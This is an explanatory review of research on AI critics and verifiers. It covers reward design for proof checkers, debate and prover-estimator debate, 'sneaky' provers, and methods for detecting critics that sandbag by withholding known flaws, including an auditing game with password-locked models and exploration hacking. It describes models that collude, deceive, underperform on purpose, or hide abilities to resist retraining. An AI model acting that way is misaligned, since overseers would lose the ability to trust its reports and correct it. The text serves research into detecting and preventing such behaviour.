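Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when training a model to check mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The model, called a verifier, listed the flaws it found and gave its own score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earned

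1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its seventh step divides by zero. A verifier that scores the proof 0 but objects to the third step, which is valid, still earns the full reward, because the reward does not depend on whether the objection is true.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of critiques to judge whether the flaws in a critique exist and justify its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a critique rated 0 gets no reward even if its score is right. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, part of the gain may come from critiques that fit its biases.

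A check like this is good at catching false claims but weaker against omissions. If a proof has two fatal flaws, a critique can justify a score of 0 by naming only one. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares critiques with a list of points they should cover. One model reads a task and two answers, but no critiques, and lists one to five decisive points. The researchers remove each critique's final choice between the answers so that the critique doesn't get credit just for choosing the right one. A frozen model then checks how the critique deals with the listed points. But a critique can still leave out a flaw that isn't on the list without being penalized.

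Shao and colleagues also trained the model that writes the proofs to critique them. When they first asked it to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then gave the whole reply a single reward. If the reply has the right format, the reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is a rating of its self-critique. The table gives the reward for some combinations, assuming the highest rating, m = 1.

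| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (admits the proof is flawed) | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 (calls it correct) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 (calls it correct) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 (reports a fatal flaw the verifier missed) | 0.76 |

The proof writer earns more reward for admitting a flaw that the verifier finds, but reporting one that the verifier misses lowers its reward by 0.24, even if its self-critique is rated perfect. The formula therefore encourages it to report only the flaws that the verifier can detect. The two models also share much of their training, because each round started the proof writer from the verifier's checkpoint, and later verifiers started from a checkpoint that combined proof writing and verification.

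In the last two rounds, models labelled new proofs in place of human experts. The verifier critiqued each proof many times, and the meta-verifier confirmed or rejected the flaws it named. If the meta-verifier confirmed none, the proof received the label 1. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but if the verifier consistently missed a proof's flaws, that proof would have entered the training data labelled as correct.

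Experts who graded the finished model's proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs for all the problems it fully solved had passed 64 rounds of its own checking. On problems it had not fully solved, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. This is good evidence that a model can learn to critique its own work on hard problems, at least where experts can supply the initial labels and confirm the final results.

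As a safeguard, Kimi K2's critic continues to train on tasks that a program can check, which serve the same purpose as the gold labels that Dash and colleagues used. The critic's accuracy on these tasks may not carry over to open-ended answers, because it could learn to be careful only on the kinds of task that a program checks.

### Paying an opponent to object

Another way to check a critique is to let the model that wrote the answer reply to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which model said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so a critic loses reward if it lets a flawed answer win.

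For example, the file-sharing function's author might claim that the function is safe. The critic replies that ann can open anna's files. If the author denies this, the critic points to the line that tests whether one path begins with another, and the judge only has to check whether "/home/anna" begins with "/home/ann". If the critic invents a bug, the author should be able to refute it in a similar way, by showing that the code handles the case correctly.

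Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but concluded that this would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a program could apply, so the two could collude by telling consistent lies.

Debate is appealing in theory because a short exchange can settle a question that would take an enormous amount of work to answer in full. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,498 primes below one million. The judge can't count them, but can ask the debater for separate counts of the lower and upper halves. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and the opponent points out which one. The judge then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

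A judge limited to quick calculations can check a proposed solution to any problem in a class called NP. Irving and colleagues proved that the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger, if two debaters argue the answer and both play perfectly. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs on the final step. Whether debate works for real models depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues describe as a question for experiments.

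"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The paper also describes how training could go wrong. Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to point out lies because they have none to practise on, and the first one to lie again would win for a while.

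### Arguments that nobody can refute

A dishonest debater can exploit the opponent's limited computing power, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the "obfuscated arguments problem". For example, if a large number is the product of two secret primes, a quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is infeasible. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and breaks this down into claims that it has no factors in the first range, none in the second, and so on. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which, and so loses the debate.

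In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a far more powerful dishonest opponent. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. For a large program, the author would need to document why every part works.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid obfuscation by changing the critic's job. The author model, called the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a claim whose estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a human judges the final claim.

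Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. If the prover picks a true claim, the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if it hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by about 1 point. Since the prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, hiding the flaw earns very little. This approach suits models that can tell an answer is wrong without finding the mistake, as Saunders and colleagues' models apparently could on logic puzzles.

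The guarantee depends on how sensitive an argument is to small errors, which the researchers measure with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε. For a debate that breaks claims down d times,

an honest prover earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1)

any prover earns on average at most P(right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P(right) is how often the prover's answers are right, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. The first line assumes that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim. Together, the two lines mean that a prover does best by answering correctly.

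If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps is far more fragile, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the whole proof almost certain to fail. The honest prover is then guaranteed only a tiny reward, so the method may reject correct arguments of this kind, although it still protects against false ones.

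The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined this sensitivity wrongly. The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one using a procedure that needs the true answers, so a developer couldn't run it. They leave experiments with language models to future work. The result concerns average payoffs, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.

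### A policy trained to deceive

Debate relies on flaws that arise on their own, but Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to produce them. They prompted a large model, the prover, to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" when solving school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored the solutions. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The verifier then trained on solutions from all earlier rounds, with an answer key showing which were correct.

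Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. After the first round, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers trained with a hundredth of the prover's compute. People given 45 seconds per solution also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be right.

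In the ideal outcome, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues proved that this outcome corresponds to an equilibrium of the game, in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real models are more limited, and nothing guarantees that training will find the equilibrium.

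A sneaky prover could supply critics with flaws that are harder to find than those contractors can invent, and Kirchner et al. and McAleese et al. both suggest using models this way. However, these errors would still be deliberate, and may not include the mistakes a model makes when it is trying to be right.

### Two copies on opposite sides

Irving and colleagues suggested giving both debaters the same weights, so that neither could win just by being stronger. They also proposed letting each debater read the other's activations, which would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute. If a policy can detect a flaw that it hides, a copy with the opposite reward can detect it too and is rewarded for reporting it.

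The same arrangement does little about a flaw that neither copy knows about. Suppose both believe that comparing the beginnings of paths is safe. To win, the critic attacks the error messages and variable names, and the author answers every point. The judge never hears about anna, and may trust the function more because it survived a hostile review. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only critiques that the model sometimes writes, so it can't teach the critic to raise this problem if the critic never does so. If one critique in a thousand mentions a folder with a similar name, a critic that writes eight critiques per answer will raise the problem about once in 125 answers, and training can build on that.

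The theorems assume this problem away, since perfect debaters have no blind spots and the ideal estimator has learned from true answers. In the closest experiment, Kirchner and colleagues also tried a verifier the same size as the prover, and it did not become harder to fool in later rounds. They suspect that a prover can predict the verifier's mistakes more easily when the two are this similar, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

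Their answer key allowed the smaller verifiers to improve. When a wrong solution convinced a verifier, the key still marked it as wrong, and it became a training example in the next round. Opposed rewards can therefore reduce a shared blind spot when something outside the two models reveals the errors. For the file-sharing function, that could be a test in which ann requests a file from anna's folder, but someone would first have to think of writing it.

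## How could one test whether a critic is holding back?

A critic sandbags when it systematically withholds flaws in certain answers, so that it looks less capable on them than it is. To show this, a developer has to establish that the critic could have identified the flaws and that the omissions depend on something other than how hard the flaws are to find, such as who wrote the answer or what a bad review would lead to.

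### Six tests

The simplest test is to plant known flaws in answers and count how many the critic reports. If it misses 30%, the developer learns how far to trust its approval, but not whether it held back or was unable to see the flaws. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that self-improving systems include planted cases "whose success is itself the alarm". For a critic, that could be a function so plainly broken that a single approval calls for an investigation. The paper also recommends keeping some data hidden from every component that proposes changes to the system. A critic trained on the planted flaws might learn to report only that kind.

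A second test compares how many flaws the critic reports in its own answers and in another model's. A lower rate for its own answers suggests leniency only if the flaws are equally hard to find, and they usually aren't. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a model aware of a flaw would logically not have produced it, so the flaws left in a model's own answers tend to be ones it has trouble detecting. Inserting identical flaws into both sets of answers removes this difference but has a drawback, discussed below.

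The developer can also ask the critic privately how likely an answer is to be wrong, and compare that score with its written critique. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) proposes treating such conflicts as software bugs. A model has an "honesty bug" if it is supposed to report faithfully but explicitly claims something that conflicts with its own judgement at the time. By this definition, a critic has no honesty bug if it privately rates the file-sharing function as unsafe but comments only on a variable name, because it made no claim about safety. The test therefore works better if the critic must end with an explicit conclusion, such as "This function has no security flaws." Even then, a bad private score may rest on a hunch the critic cannot turn into a specific complaint.

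In a fourth test, the developer varies the stated consequences of the critic's review. The answer under review stays the same, so neither the difficulty of the flaw nor a blind spot can explain a change in the critique. The main confounder is that any mention of high stakes may make a model more lenient, as seems to have happened with the judges that Gupta and colleagues tested. Reversing the consequence would help separate these explanations. Suppose the critic is first told that a bad review will get the author retrained, and later that a good review will. A critic biased toward protecting the author should become more lenient in the first case and harsher in the second, while one that merely avoids conflict should be lenient in both. If the critic doesn't treat the stated consequence as real, its review may not change at all.

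Another test is to fine-tune the critic on a few verified critiques. A handful of examples can't teach a model much about file permissions, so if the critic then finds many more flaws in new code, it probably had most of the skill already. But an honest critic may also improve, because the examples show it what kind of comment the developer wants. If the critic's detection rate rises far more for flaws in its own answers than for the same flaws in other models' answers, unclear instructions are a poor explanation for the improvement.

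The last test is to check the critic's activations for signs of a flaw, or of deception, when its critique mentions no flaw. The probes used for this can pick up something else, such as the difficulty of the problem. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), they also vary between models and generalise poorly across kinds of deception, so a probe trained on false statements may not recognise an omission. Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Mukherjee and Sitaram could flip judges' verdicts by editing activations starting at a median of 58% of the way through the network, before the layers where the verdict first became readable. A developer could likewise suppress a suspected signal of withholding and see whether the missing flaw appears in the critique.

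### How many flaws does a comparison need?

Suppose a developer plants 200 flaws in a critic's own answers and 200 equally hard ones in another model's answers. The critic reports 70% of the flaws in its own answers and 80% of those in the other model's. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.043

The difference of 10 percentage points is therefore about 2.3 standard errors. If the critic treated both groups alike, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

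Smaller differences require many more flaws. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A test needs about 1,100 flaws per group to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 75%, and about 290 to distinguish 80% from 70%. With 200 per group, it would miss the 10-point difference roughly a third of the time.

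A paired design needs fewer flaws. Gupta and colleagues had each judge rate the same answers under every condition, so that each answer served as its own control. A developer could similarly put each of 200 flaws into both a critic's own answer and another model's. Suppose the critic reports 132 flaws in both places, 28 only in the other model's answer, 8 only in its own, and 32 in neither. The rates are still 80% and 70%, but the standard error falls to

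√((0.14 + 0.04 − 0.10²)/200) ≈ 0.029

and the difference is now 3.4 standard errors.

A single flaw that the critic reports in one condition and omits in the other is weak evidence, because models don't always respond the same way twice. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of a judge's results on individual prompts changed when the researchers reran an identical comparison. The two models were evenly matched, which makes such changes more likely. A developer can measure this noise by running one of the conditions twice.

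The test also needs flawless answers. If the critic objects to 30% of another model's flawless answers but only 15% of its own, it is generally less inclined to criticise its own work. This bias is worth fixing, but it could produce the gap in detection even if the critic reported every flaw it recognised.

### Why planted flaws can miss the effect

Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient on-policy, when they rated work they had just produced. A planted flaw is something the model didn't write, so the critic may treat it as someone else's mistake and report it, even if it would stay silent about one of its own. The critic would then report planted flaws as often in its own answers as in other models' answers, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it is impartial.

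The alternative is to collect flaws that a model makes by itself and confirm them independently. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a program that proves logical statements, to confirm that pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable. When asked about the security of their own vulnerable code, the models identified 70 of 89 cases (78.7%). The experiment didn't test them on other models' code, so it doesn't show whether they missed the other 19 through leniency or ignorance. If it had included 89 flaws from other models, the detection rates would have had to differ by at least about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant.

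Using naturally occurring flaws also brings back the problem that a model is worst at spotting its own mistakes. A test can get around this by leaving the critic's own answer unchanged and varying only the stated consequences or the reward. If the critic reports a flaw in one condition but regularly omits it in the other, it was evidently able to detect the flaw.

### The auditing game

Most research on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is about tests of what a model can do. In early studies, researchers told models to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one that instructed a model to answer wrongly if the right answer could provide dangerous information. Such experiments show that a model can underperform when told to, but not that it would do so without being told. Researchers have since built "model organisms", which are models trained to have a particular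 fault so that others can study it. Some are password-locked, so they underperform unless the prompt contains a certain string. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used password-locked models in a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The red team prepared five models. Two, called Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers made from a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had learned to imitate one with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were honest decoys. The red team gave two of them distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

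The blue team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, but classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three decoys and was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one decoy but no longer flagged Oak, so it classified two of the five correctly.

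The table shows how the ten methods fared. An asterisk marks methods the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Cedar's errors looked like a weaker model's, and the decoys' habits looked suspicious |
| Prompting for better performance | Some decoys improved as much as the sandbaggers |
| Having the model write as if it were the user | Sandbaggers did not give themselves away more than honest models |
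| Probes for deception | Detected Cedar on many tasks, failed on Oak, and reacted to double negatives |
| Probes for sandbagging* | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding random noise to the weights* | Sometimes restored performance, but unreliably, and also improved models that weren't sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features* | Found some suspicious features, but might also have raised false alarms |
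| Training on one correct example of the same task | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but also improved some honest models |
| Training on an example of a different task | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training to stop refusing harmful requests | Restored no hidden performance |

Training on a single example was the most effective method, but it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It raised one decoy's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, so the blue team continued to suspect that model. In a later analysis, the training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, although Oak's password raised it by only 13. The improvement after training can therefore overstate how much ability a model was hiding.

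A developer who only wants better critiques may not need to know whether the critic was sandbagging before training. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

Another decoy, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the blue team already trusted, with extra layers that did nothing. The added layers made it look larger, so the blue team expected it to perform better and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. A developer who overestimates a critic's ability could likewise conclude that it is holding back when it misses flaws it cannot detect.

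The game covered only tasks with clear right answers and included too few models to give reliable detection rates. The red team had also trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might leave more clues or resist detection more actively.

### Has anyone tested critiques directly?

No published experiment seems to test whether an ordinary critic withholds flaws it knows about in its own model's answers. In the closest work, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model to withhold some of the security vulnerabilities it found in short pieces of code. They trained it to report the types that a weaker overseer could find alone and to keep quiet about the types the overseer would usually miss.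 The model still identified most of the withheld vulnerabilities in its private reasoning, so it hadn't lost the ability to find them.

A critic that withholds only the flaws it expects its developer to miss would do well on a test made up of flaws the developer can easily find. The test therefore also needs planted flaws that the critic would expect the developer to miss. Prompting didn't bring out the withheld vulnerabilities, even over many turns. Further training was harder to interpret, because the same training also made the original, honest model much worse at the task. If a critic still reports few flaws after such training, it may be withholding them, or the training may have damaged its ability.

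However, anyone who could read the model's private reasoning would have caught it. Finke and colleagues expect that future models may be able to withhold flaws without writing their reasoning down. The experiment also didn't test whether a critic would report some flaws and leave out others, because each piece of code contained only one vulnerability.

Work on naturally occurring sandbagging is closer to that problem. In 2026, researchers studied models that nobody had trained or told to underperform. They reworded medical questions to make the user seem ill-intentioned without changing the question itself, and excluded replies that refused or dwelt on ethics. The models tended to give less advice, but its quality was about the same. The effect was small and inconsistent, and it might be a mild form of refusal. A critic that behaved this way would report fewer flaws, but every flaw it reported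 could be real, so checking each one would not reveal that it had left others out.

### Does training remove sandbagging on tasks people can check?

Joe Carlsmith's essay *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* suggests that developers may often be able to stop sandbagging without detecting it first. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it and people can check whether it has been done. The hypothesis excludes wildly superhuman models. Carlsmith gives the example of a computer whose owner doesn't know how to hack it but can tell when a model has, because only a successful hacker could make a blue banana appear on it. Even if the model would otherwise hide this ability, the owner can reward it whenever the banana appears.

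Carlsmith is unsure whether the hypothesis is true. In its favour, the knowledge is already in the model, so training only has to bring it out. The main difficulty is that the model can avoid ever seriously trying to hack the computer, which leaves reinforcement learning nothing to reward.

Researchers call this strategy exploration hacking. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains that it is easiest when the model already knows which action would earn the reward and that action is very different from the ones it takes. Withholding a known flaw can meet both conditions. For example, a critic that knows about a subtle vulnerability can comment on variable names instead, and random variation in its wording is unlikely to produce a description of the vulnerability.

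Training a critic on expert demonstrations makes it harder for the critic to hold back. Redwood Research argues that a model trained this way should reach at least the experts' level on similar inputs, or the highest level it can imitate. A critic trained on expert reviews could therefore no longer hide the kinds of flaws that experts find, though it could still hide others. It might also learn to recognise the kind of code that appears in the examples and keep withholding flaws in other code.

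In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues tested part of this argument on models they had trained to underperform on chosen tasks. Some of these models resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks while still performing well on others. Training on correct examples quickly restored their abilities. The models had learned fairly simple strategies, so this doesn't show how a model that had developed its own strategy would respond. It does suggest that training on a few verified critiques could recover abilities in a critic that a reward alone cannot.

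Carlsmith adds that exploration hacking can be risky for the model. If the model hides an ability and the developer turns out to have good examples, training on them may change the motives the model was trying to protect. Hiding an ability is therefore safe only on tasks the model is confident people cannot do. A developer can mix in planted flaws that look too subtle for people to find, so that the critic can't tell which omissions the developer will notice.

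### Objections to the hypothesis

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected with the example of a model that has a secret slogan for starting an AI rebellion. Developers could test a proposed slogan by checking whether it makes another copy of the model misbehave. But the model can almost guarantee that it never produces the slogan, and nobody else can supply an example. The commenter wasn't sure that such a slogan was realistic. A flaw that only the critic knows about would be similar, except that people can study the code and may find the flaw themselves.

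Another objection was that the hypothesis depends on how "capable" is defined. Researchers often call a model capable of a task if brief fine-tuning gets it to do the task, which would make the hypothesis true by definition. One proposed alternative counts a model as capable if it would do the task whenever that served its own goals. This suggests that a developer could test a critic by rewarding a copy of it for breaking into the file-sharing site, then checking whether the critic had reported the weaknesses the copy used. If the copy regularly reads anna's files through a flaw that the critic never mentions, the model can evidently find the flaw. The critic may still have missed it, because the model may search less persistently when reviewing code than when attacking it.

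Another commenter doubted that checking is always easier than doing, since a capable AI might produce a fake solution more convincing than a real one. The reply was that such a task isn't checkable in Carlsmith's sense. This protects the hypothesis but reduces the number of tasks the hypothesis covers.

### A stated flaw and a missing one

A developer can often easily check a critic's claim that a function has a particular flaw. If the critic writes that ann can open anna's files, the developer can log in as ann and try. Carlsmith's hypothesis therefore gives some reason to expect that training can get critics to report such flaws.

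The hypothesis doesn't cover a critic's claim that it has listed every flaw, because people usually can't verify that claim. For small programs, a tool such as Z3 can sometimes prove that a specific kind of flaw is absent, but no such proof is available for a long report or a research plan.

Developers can use planted flaws to estimate roughly how many natural flaws a critic leaves out. If the critic reports 16 of 20 planted flaws (80%) and 8 natural ones, the developer might infer that there were 8/0.8 = 10 natural flaws and that the critic left out 2. This assumes that the critic is as able and as willing to report natural flaws as planted ones. If it reports only half of the natural flaws, there were 16, and it left out 8.
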